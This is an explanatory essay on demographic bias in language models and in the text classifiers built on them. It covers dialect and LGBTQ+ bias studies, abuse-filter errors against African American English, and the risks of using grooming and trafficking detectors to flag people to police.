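# Demographic Bias in Language Models and the Risks of Using Them to Flag People to the Police

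## How a text classifier comes to mark someone as a suspect

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of writing a score for belonging to some category, such as spam. When the category is a crime, the score is also a judgement about a person, so a high score for "grooming" marks someone in the chat as a possible sex offender. Many classifiers now rest on language models, which are programs trained to predict missing or following words in very large collections of text. Those collections include prejudiced writing about Black people, gay people and sex workers. This raises concern about demographic bias, a systematic difference in how a model describes, scores or misjudges people of different groups.

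Such classifiers are used in several settings connected to police work. Grooming detectors scan chats for adults who are luring children into sexual contact. Trafficking classifiers scan online escort advertisements for signs that someone is forcing the advertised person to sell sex. Police forces can also run language models on material they already hold. Chatbot companies scan their users' conversations and refer some users to the authorities. *Our commitment to community safety*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, explains that the company investigates serious cases using structured criteria and notifies police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of such referrals at more than 200 for that quarter and notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Reports of child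 exploitation go to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for January to June 2026. Neither figure shows how many of the people reported had done anything wrong.

### From language model to classifier

The cheapest way to build a classifier leaves the language model as it is. A model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns any passage into a list of numbers, called a representation, and passages with similar wording and meaning tend to get similar lists. The developer collects chats that people have labelled "grooming" or "not grooming", runs each one through the model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting lists. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number x by a weight w, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between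 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Only the weights and the constant b come from the labelled chats. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators*, built a grooming detector this way, representing each stretch of chat with 768 numbers, because it takes far less computing than retraining BERT. However, the representation may also reflect traits of the writer, such as dialect, and training can give those traits weight even if no one intended it.

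In fine-tuning, the developer trains the language model itself further on the labelled examples, adjusting its internal weights to the task. This costs more and usually gives better results. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out a limitation that applies to both methods: the classifier has no access to the written policy that the labellers followed, and can only infer it from what the texts marked unsafe have in common. If the labelled offenders happen to share something incidental, such as a regional way of writing or a habit of explicit sexual talk, the classifier may count that as evidence of guilt.

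The newest method needs no labelled examples. The developer writes a prompt containing the policy and the text, and a large language model classifies the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, works this way and also outputs its reasoning. The developer can revise the policy in an afternoon without retraining the model. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that a reasoning model is slow and expensive to run on everything. In some domains, such as self-harm, the company therefore first runs small, fast classifiers tuned to miss little, then sends the text they flag to the reasoning model. A person's message may go through two classifiers with different weaknesses before any human looks at it.

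The choice of method affects accuracy more on some tasks than on others. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients* (2026) compares all three methods on public test sets. Prompting without examples sorted 64.4% of questions into the right type, compared with 93.4% for a simple formula on fixed representations and 96.6% for fine-tuning. In telling positive film reviews from negative ones, prompting was 93.0% accurate and the simple formula 87.9%, with fine-tuning slightly ahead of both. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tests of this sort, while costing much less and responding much faster. Stronger large models have appeared since, though cost still matters to a platform that wants to scan every message. None of these tests resembles the search for a groomer. The film reviews, for example,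 are split roughly evenly between good and bad, and people seldom disagree about which is which.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The system flags a text when its score is above a threshold that somebody has picked. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an online course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

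Suppose a platform scans 1,000 chats, of which 50 really are grooming. The counts below are invented.

| | Grooming | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) | 59 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scanned chats that are guilty, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of guilty chats that the classifier flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent chats that it flags, 19 out of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged chats that are guilty, 40 out of 59, or about 68%.

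People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the chance that an innocent user is flagged, which is only 2% here. A police officer who receives a flag needs to know the precision, the share of flags that are correct. In this example, almost one flag in three points to an innocent person. Precision also drops as the base rate drops, and real grooming is much rarer than one chat in twenty. Accuracy is of little help, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 chats in 1,000, compared with 971 for the classifier in the table.

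Raising the threshold reduces both false positives and true positives. A higher threshold might flag 30 of the guilty chats and 5 of the innocent ones, which raises precision to 86% and cuts recall to 60%. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of one half minimises expected harm only when the two errors are equally harmful. More generally, if a false positive does harm F, a false negative does harm M, and the score is a sound estimate of probability, flagging a text minimises expected harm when the score exceeds F / (F + M). Someone who thinks that reporting an innocent person is nine times as bad as missing a guilty one should set the threshold at 0.9. Few people will agree on that ratio. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, observe that police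 may care most about not missing dangerous people, while the communities they police may care most about not being mistaken for them.

At best, a classifier's scores are calibrated, which means that nine in ten of the texts scoring 0.9 come from guilty people. This does not mean that a particular person whose text scores 0.9 is 90% likely to be guilty. *Classification* warns against reading such a score as a fact about one individual, and adds that scores calibrated across a whole population need not be calibrated within each group.

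### Three meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for several different faults. The first is stereotyped association, in which a language model links a group with a trait, such as criminality, in the text it produces or the probabilities it assigns. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists this separately from poorer performance for some social groups. The separation is justified because a model can have either fault without the other.

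Poorer performance shows up in a classifier as unequal error rates. Suppose that 200 of the 950 innocent chats in the table are in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and that 12 of the 19 false positives come from those 200. The false positive rate is then 6% for these writers and just under 1% for everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, so a developer who published only that number would miss the difference. Leaving race out of the data does not solve the problem, because text is full of slight clues that together can reveal a person's group.

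Equal error rates are a contested goal. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, even the best possible predictor will usually have different error rates for each, and forcing them to match can make its decisions worse for some people. *Classification* argues that comparing error rates still shows who is harmed by the mistakes and gives developers a reason to collect better data. Equalizing error rates achieves nothing when the labels used to measure them reflect past injustice.

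Scanning one group's texts more than another's can do harm even when a classifier is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose two groups are the same size and the false positive rate is 2% for both. If a company scans 10,000 innocent texts from one group and 1,000 from the other, it will wrongly flag 200 texts from the first and 20 from the second. American schools are a current example. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026), in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag*, write that schools attended mostly by Black and brown students are more likely to use surveillance technology, and cite cases in which monitoring led to students being wrongfully disciplined or arrested.

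Watching a group more closely also leads to more recorded offences, which then seem to justify closer watching. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this happens in a mathematical model of software that directs police patrols. Arrests made on patrol are fed back into the software, which sends officers to the same neighbourhoods again, regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes that residents report weakens this feedback loop but does not end it. The proof concerns patrols, not chats, but a text classifier would run the same risk if its developers used arrests that followed from earlier flags as labels for the next version.

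Different sources of bias need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer who improves a smile detector that works badly on women by adding more pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a program that rates job candidates, but it fails because his labels are human ratings that already favour men. For the same reason, more data from an under-represented group does not help a crime classifier whose labels record whom the police chose to arrest.

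### The case against direct police use

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that a grooming detector should "never be used directly by law enforcement agencies". Direct use here means that police run the classifier themselves, or treat its flag as sufficient reason to investigate a person. The argument has four premises:

1. Language models carry demographic bias.
2. The bias survives when a developer turns the model into a classifier.
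3. The classifier's errors fall more heavily on particular groups, among them racial minorities, sex workers, LGBTQI+ people and people who date online.
4. Police action makes those errors costly to the people concerned.

Therefore, police should not use the flags directly.

The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between bias in the numerical representations of words and bias in the tasks built on them. Most later work on fine-tuned models agreed, although some of the disagreement may come from researchers measuring the two kinds of bias in incompatible ways.

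Prompting seems to be different. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure of bias with and without prompting. It gave several models sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often a model linked each occupation with "he" than with "she", first from the model's raw word probabilities and then from its answers to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. In a separate question-answering test, the correlation for sexual orientation was weaker, with a lower bound of 0.47. A high correlation means that the pattern of bias persists, but its size can still change. In the largest Llama model tested, prompting without examples cut the average bias from about 22% to 10%. The pronoun test also doesn't measure how often a prompted model would mistake a sex worker's chat for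 grooming. Measuring that would require testing the classifier itself on sex workers' texts.

The third premise could be true even if the second were false, because skewed labels can cause unequal errors in a classifier built on a language model with no stereotypes. The fourth depends on the people who handle a flag before it reaches the police. A careful reviewer may reject a bad flag, but Suresh and Guttag warn that people may also trust a program's output too much or interpret it to fit what they already believe.

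Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how using classifiers compares with policing without them. Police who ignore classifiers still act on tips and hunches, which have their own biases, and a groomer whom nobody flags may go on to abuse a child. There are also reasons for caution besides demographic bias. In the invented table, 19 of the 59 people flagged are innocent, which would be a reason not to send an officer to the home of everyone flagged even if the 19 were representative of the public.

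## Racial, gender and sexual-identity bias inside language models

The case against direct police use of language models starts from the premise that the models carry demographic bias. Researchers test this by changing one thing about a text, such as the group it mentions or the writer's dialect, and recording how the model's output changes. Some measure the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, while others ask it for a rating or a yes-or-no answer. Depending on the method, the same model can look prejudiced against a minority group, neutral, or even biased in the group's favour.

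### Tests that name a group

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, by Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), is usually cited for racial and gender bias. Its results concern gender and religion, which makes it an odd source for claims about racial bias. The experiments used a single model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Liang and colleagues measured bias in single words separately from bias in whole sentences. For single words, they gave GPT-2 two openings that differed only in the person, such as "He worked as a" and "She worked as a", and compared the probabilities of every word that could come next. A quantity called the KL divergence turns the comparison into one number:

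KL = Σ p(w | he) × log [ p(w | he) / p(w | she) ]

The sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. However, some associations are legitimate. After "The man performing surgery is a", "doctor" should be likely because of the surgery. The researchers therefore also checked that the model still gave the right word a high probability.

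To measure bias in whole sentences, the researchers had GPT-2 complete prompts and used a separate classifier to rate how favourably each sentence presented the person. On prompts about respect, the share of unfavourable sentences differed between men and women by 16 percentage points. Removing gender information from the model's representation of the preceding text before it produced each new word cut this gap to 0.3 points. On prompts about occupations, the gap fell less, from 8.4 points to 3.4.

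For religion, the remedy's measured effect depended on the test. On StereoSet, a set of ready-made sentences, GPT-2 favoured the stereotype 58% of the time, where 50% would be even. The remedy could bring this down to 50% with almost no loss of fluency. But human raters saw little change, with their average fairness score for sentences about religion rising from 3.93 to 4.00 out of 5. Some of GPT-2's original completions were still offensive. It continued an opening about a Muslim with extremism and terrorism, and one about a man with the solicitation of young girls at a middle school. These are the paper's illustrations, so they don't show how often such text appeared.

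WinoQueer, an English test of anti-LGBTQ+ bias, also uses paired sentences. Felkner and colleagues built it in 2023 from stereotypes that queer people had reported. Beuk and Spanakis (2026) describe the test and adapt it to Dutch in *WinoQueer-NL*. The English version combines 11 sentence templates with 60 first names, nine identity labels and 177 stereotypes to make 45,540 pairs. One sentence might be "Daniel is gay and confused", and its partner replaces "gay" with "straight". The English list includes stereotypes that bear directly on grooming detection, such as "are groomers", "are predators" and "are a danger to children".

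The score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the shared words a higher probability in the stereotyped sentence. Leaving out "gay" and "straight" reduces the chance that a model scores badly just because one of those words is more common. A score of 50 means the model favours each kind of sentence equally often. The English models in the original study averaged 66.5.

For the Dutch version, Beuk and Spanakis asked 43 Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people which of the translated stereotypes they recognised. They kept 145 of the 171 stereotypes and added 22 that the participants suggested. They then tested 13 models on the resulting 42,906 pairs. The average score of 50.5 suggests almost no bias, but bias appears when the identities are scored separately.

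| Identity | Partner sentence says | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | cis | 79 | 38 | 98 |
| Transgender | cis | 74 | 24 | 97 |
| Pansexual | straight | 60 | 37 | 88 |
| Bisexual | straight | 59 | 43 | 79 |
| Lesbian | straight | 55 | 29 | 78 |
| Asexual | straight | 51 | 25 | 71 |
| LGBTQ | either | 46 | 21 | 80 |
| Queer | either | 40 | 12 | 65 |
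| Gay | straight | 37 | 6 | 66 |

One small Llama model scored 96 for non-binary people and 6 for gay people. The 6 is not evidence of fairness or favouritism towards gay people, since Beuk and Spanakis warn that a score also depends on how common and natural the comparison word is. The two identities with the highest averages are the only ones whose comparison sentence always says "cis" or "cisgender", so the oddness of those words may explain some of their result. The score also measures how often a model favours the stereotype, but not how strongly. How offensive people found a stereotype had almost no relation to how strongly the models favoured it, with correlations below 0.12 in every model. All 13 models are small by current standards, and the largest has under four billion parameters.

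### Judging a writer by dialect

People seldom state their race in a chat, but their grammar and spelling may suggest it. Sociolinguists have studied how people judge speakers by their language since 1960 with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and say what they think of each speaker. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). Nature published a version that year as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

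The main material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. Nothing in the prompt mentioned race. For each adjective x, they then averaged a log ratio over all the pairs:

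association(x) = average of log [ p(x | African American English text) / p(x | Standard American English text) ]

A positive result means that the adjective is more likely after African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.002 after the African American English text and 0.001 after its partner, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers repeated the test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two versions gave similar results.

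Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives language models associate with African American English and with Black people. They used 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4, and took the adjectives from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans to pick words describing racial groups. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt explicitly named Black people, its top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the adjectives linked to the dialect were on average even less favourable than those Americans chose for Black people in the 1930s.

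The researchers tested eight individual features of the dialect, including "ain't", "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be" in the dream tweet. Each one alone was enough to make the models associate a text more strongly with the stereotypical adjectives, and the effect was stronger for texts with more of these features.

The most alarming results come from hypothetical trials. In one, the prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text written by the defendant. The researchers counted how often the models gave "convicted" a higher probability than "acquitted". The conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. In the other trial, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life imprisonment and death. The death-sentence rate was 27.7% for African American English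 and 22.8% for Standard American English. Every model that the researchers could test this way showed the gap in convictions. Every model except T5 showed the gap in death sentences, and the exception was due to "base", one of the four T5 versions tested.

A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so conviction rates above 60% for both dialects mainly show that the task had no sensible answer. Comparing the dialects is still informative, because convictions were 6.6 percentage points more common for African American English and death sentences were 4.9 points more common. These figures combine paired and unpaired tweets, so differences in subject matter may explain some of the gap. People make similar judgements. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American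 English.

### What human feedback changed

Chatbot developers usually train a model on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and the training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. To see whether this reduces racial bias, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They averaged the ratings, from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), of the adjectives each model most strongly associated with the prompt. When the prompt named Black people, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the only cue was dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance.

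Larger models were better at processing African American English, but their dialect stereotypes were stronger. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers recognise and remove open racism, but that nobody was screening for prejudice about dialect. Siva Reddy, a computational linguist at McGill University, told Gupta in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that developers "put patches" on the problems they find, and that the field needs methods that change models more fundamentally.

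GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in ways besides human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) controlled for this better by applying three methods of training on human preferences to the same model, Llama 3 8B. They then repeated one of the methods on a Mistral model. The associations with dialect changed little under any method, and translating the training examples into African American English didn't remove them.

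But the associations themselves did not match the earlier findings. Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. When the prompts named race, the top traits for African Americans were unfavourable on average in all the models tested, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues had found in GPT-4. So the pattern of favourable associations with race but unfavourable ones with dialect appears in some models and not others. The finding that training on human preferences leaves dialect associations largely unchanged has held up better, although Barnhart and colleagues used a light form of training, with data not designed to reduce dialect bias.

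### Objections to the dialect method

Barnhart and colleagues, who have used the method themselves, caution that all the texts come from social media, so the results may not be purely about dialect and may not hold for the messages people usually send to a language model. People also tweeted the African American English versions spontaneously, while paid annotators rewrote them to produce the other half of each pair, which probably made the rewritten versions tidier as well as more standard. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models react badly to any dialect, or to any departure from the standard, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

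Translation can also change a text's meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checks for this by comparing sentiment labels on 17,479 tweets and their translations. Gemma-3, one of its six models, gave both versions the same label in 84.9% of pairs. The researchers then kept only examples where translating the text back into African American English left the label unchanged and native speakers found the wording natural. Agreement rose only to 86.6%, so poor translation seems to explain little of that model's inconsistency.

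In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) presented 260 sentences in several varieties of English to ten models that anyone can download, and measured the probabilities of adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. As a check, they replaced the dialect text with a trivial detail, such as whether a person likes red or blue. This also shifted the probabilities, and the shifts caused by dialect were only modestly larger.

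In the roommate test, African American English also made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable, whereas a straightforward stereotype would raise one and lower the other. "Dirty" rose more, so the overall effect was still unfavourable.

Unfamiliarity might explain part of this. In Abdullah and Orji's tests, perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, averaged 243 for African American English and 71 for Standard American English. Varieties with higher perplexity also drew more negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92, but this is weak evidence because the tests covered only four varieties. The earlier result on model size is evidence against this explanation, since African American English was less unexpected to larger models, yet they showed stronger prejudice.

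A classifier may misclassify a message because of a stereotype or because of unfamiliar spelling. The difference matters more to a developer than to the person who wrote the message, because training on more text in the dialect might fix errors caused by unfamiliar spelling but leave the stereotype in place.

### Results on newer models

Despite these problems, tests on newer models have mostly found a penalty for African American English, though its size varies widely. In Abdullah and Orji's study, the dialect made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average across the three settings, but only 3% more probable when the model was assessing a tenant. All ten models showed the penalty in the roommate test, and nine showed it in the neighbour test.

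In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets, but had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives. They reported the gaps as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two versions' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

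When the models rated each tweet separately, most gaps were small to moderate. One of the largest was for "articulate", at 0.59 to 0.69 in favour of Standard American English. When both versions appeared in the same prompt, the gaps generally widened, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Most chat classifiers score one conversation at a time, so the gaps from separate ratings are probably a better guide to their bias. A system that ranks several suspects against one another would be closer to the side-by-side test.

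Kondapally and colleagues also tried naming the dialect in the prompt. When the models rated tweets side by side, naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model, which the researchers present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The two experiments are not quite comparable, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and supplied no sample of writing, while Kondapally and colleagues gave the model both a tweet and a label for its dialect. When the models rated tweets separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three models.

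*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest of the new tests, covering 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them, much as a prompted classifier would. The models labeled the African American English texts as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often, and labeled their writers as educated 69 points less often. Every model showed both gaps.

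Those questions are partly about style, and a reader might call a text informal without thinking less of its author. Style is a less plausible explanation for the results on intelligence, where "yes" answers fell by 18 points on average, and on anger, where they rose by 15. Eighteen of the 19 models were also more likely to label the texts toxic, an error that matters for abuse filters. One weakness is that Törnberg inserted the dialect features systematically into a small number of texts, so the features may be denser there than in ordinary writing.

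### Where the gap disappears or reverses

The same 19 models behaved differently when a name was the only cue. Törnberg put first names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names whose biographies were otherwise identical. The average advantage was 3.1 percentage points for Black names and 7.6 points for Arab names, and the advantage for Arab names was statistically significant in 12 of the models. Human employers show the opposite bias in field experiments, where they call back applicants with minority names less often.

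The advantage extended beyond hiring. Most models also rated people with Asian or Hispanic names as more intelligent than people with white names, by about four points on average. The penalties were often tiny. Black names made "aggressive" 1.2 points more likely, a difference that appeared in 18 of 19 models but was statistically significant in only one. The penalty for Black names was larger for self-discipline, at 6 points. Whether these models appear to favour or disfavour minorities therefore depends on whether one looks only at hiring or only at self-discipline.

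Törnberg suggests that because journalists and auditors often test for name discrimination in hiring, developers have trained models hard against it and overcorrected. This explanation fits the pattern, but it remains a conjecture because the study did not vary the training. The study also cannot show whether the models favour women, because each comparison used two names of the same gender.

Some dialect results are also favourable or close to neutral. In Kondapally and colleagues' separate ratings, the gap for "determined" was negligible in all three models. Abdullah and Orji found that Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety that educated Nigerians use, drew fewer negative adjectives than Standard American English, while Nigerian Pidgin drew more. Speakers of both Nigerian varieties are mostly Black, so a general bias against Black people's English cannot explain the difference.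 The formal variety's prestige might explain it, or the models may not have associated the formal sentences with Nigeria, especially since a language model had produced the Nigerian versions.

### Why the results differ

Törnberg's study offers the most informative comparison of names and dialect because it uses the same models and question for both. When asked whether a person was hireable, the models gave Black names a 3-point advantage and African American English a 31-point penalty. A developer who tested only with names would have missed the larger effect. Chats contain plenty of dialect and often no real name, so the dialect result seems more relevant to a grooming detector. Hiring is still very different from policing, and researchers have separately tested policing tasks such as emergency dispatch.

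Results also depend on how researchers read the model's output. A small difference in the probability of "lazy" may never change a yes to a no, but a model near the boundary between two answers may change its answer after a slight change in wording. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for each experiment because small rewordings can shift the probabilities unpredictably. Kondapally and colleagues likewise ran each rating five times and took the majority answer.

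*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten published bias tests on the same ten leading models and found that the tests disagreed on which models were worst. A company can therefore cite a test on which its model does well while a critic cites one on which it does badly, and both can report their results accurately.

### Do stereotype scores predict a classifier's errors?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between a language model's score on a stereotype test and how unfairly a classifier built on it behaves. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which is used in much of the research on this question. WEAT measures, for example, whether the numerical representations of women's names lie closer to those of words about family than to those of words about careers. In some of their settings the relation was negative, meaning that higher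 stereotype scores went with less unfair classifiers.

One possible reason for the lack of correlation is that the stereotype test and the classifier measured different things. The stereotype test might have covered careers, for example, while the classifier dealt with another subject. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with a stereotype test built from the same words as the task. It found moderate to high correlations on WinoBias, which tests whether a program can match a pronoun to the right occupation when the gender is unexpected, but still little or no correlation for hate-speech detection. Searching for groomers is much more like hate-speech detection than WinoBias, since it also involves labelling people's messages as harmful.

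Results for fine-tuned language models are similarly mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) fine-tuned five models to guess people's occupations from their biographies, then compared gender bias in the guesses with several stereotype scores. Scores from a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the bias, while scores from CrowS-Pairs, a popular set of sentence pairs, correlated less well. Neither result is strong evidence, because only five models were tested.

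*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that the correlation between a model's stereotype score and its bias on a task can depend on which dataset the score comes from. An earlier experiment had found a strong correlation when the score came from the same dataset as the task. When the score came from a different dataset, r² fell to 0.025, meaning that the score accounted for 2.5% of the variation in task bias. A developer choosing a model would normally have only the second kind of score, from a public test unrelated to grooming.

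Bias may be easier to predict in prompted models. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews the conflicting evidence and notes that studies of prompting and of tasks such as summarization have found stronger links, while links after fine-tuning are often weak. The high correlations in the pronoun test by Sivakumar and colleagues fit this pattern. But the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports the opposite for decisions, and predicting a pronoun is much simpler than judging whether an adult is grooming a child.

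A good WEAT score does not show that a model will be unbiased in use. In the 2024 reanalysis, word representations with a WEAT score of zero still left a gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers not to rely on WEAT-style scores to judge a model, and to build test sets for the application itself. For a grooming detector, this means collecting innocent chats from the groups who might be at risk of being wrongly flagged and counting how many the classifier flags.

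## How classifiers misread dialect and queer speech

Researchers have counted these misreadings most thoroughly in abuse filters, the classifiers that websites use to find insults and hate speech. Large sets of labelled tweets are public, and for years anyone could test text on Perspective, a free filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw, which is now retiring it. Websites usually use abuse filters to decide whether a post stays online, not whether to report its author to the police. But the filters' errors show how labellers' misunderstandings lead to high abuse scores for innocent writers.

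### From a wrong label to a wrong flag

"I saw his ass yesterday" is a harmless sentence in African American English, where "his ass" can mean "him". Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and traces errors like it to the training data.

A classifier's errors can start with how developers collect its training texts. Few ordinary posts are abusive, so developers often search for abuse by keyword. One set of about 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues examined began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. Annotators marked 77% of the tweets offensive and only 17% neither offensive nor hateful, so a classifier trained on the set has few innocent tweets to learn from.

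Annotators typically see only the text, not who wrote it or to whom. An annotator who doesn't know the idiom may well mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 training tweets contain the word "ass", of which 240 insult someone and 160 are harmless. The annotators label the insults correctly but also mark 100 of the harmless tweets offensive, so 340 of the 400 are labeled offensive. The classifier learns to react to the word regardless of what the writer meant. If a harmless sentence contains "ass" and its other words, such as "I", "saw" and "yesterday", don't affect the score, the classifier scores it at about 0.85 and flags it at any threshold below that.

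Perfect labels would lower the share to 240 out of 400, or 60%. A classifier that scores words individually, with a threshold of one half, would still flag the sentence because the developers collected too few harmless examples. A language model also uses the surrounding words and could learn to separate "saw his ass" from "you're an ass", but only if the annotators had labelled them differently. Wrong labels and unbalanced collection are therefore separate faults, and correcting one may not correct the other.

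### Racial bias in hate-speech detection

Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, using a program that judges dialect from word choice. Other researchers had built the program from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race. In the set of 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". In a second set, of 100,000 tweets, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive". Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets not used in training.

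| Training set | Wrong label | False positive rate, African American English | False positive rate, white-aligned English | Accuracy, African American English | Accuracy, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

"White-aligned" is the researchers' term for the English typical of white users. In the first row, the classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Most tweets in the dialect were labelled "offensive", so a classifier heavily biased towards that label was usually right. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier slightly favoured Black users.

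The 46.3% figure is probably too low because the test treated the annotators' labels as correct. When an annotator wrongly marked a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counted the classifier's error as a success.

Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, so Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors "offensive". This comparison assumes that tweets from each group are equally toxic on average, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets. All five classifiers predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English.

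Annotators' attitudes explain some of this. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The original study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), found that annotators' race had no effect on their ratings of the dialect. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore help less than one would expect.

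Developers also use these filters to clean training text, so the filters' errors can carry over into language models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that such filters disproportionately remove African American English, and that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training sets. A model trained on the remaining text will have less exposure to the dialect.

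### Identity words and drag queens

The same mechanism can make a classifier treat a neutral word such as "gay" as toxic. If most training comments that contain the word are insults, the word alone raises a comment's toxicity score, and the classifier may flag someone who writes about being gay. Lucas Dixon and colleagues described this fault in 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences.

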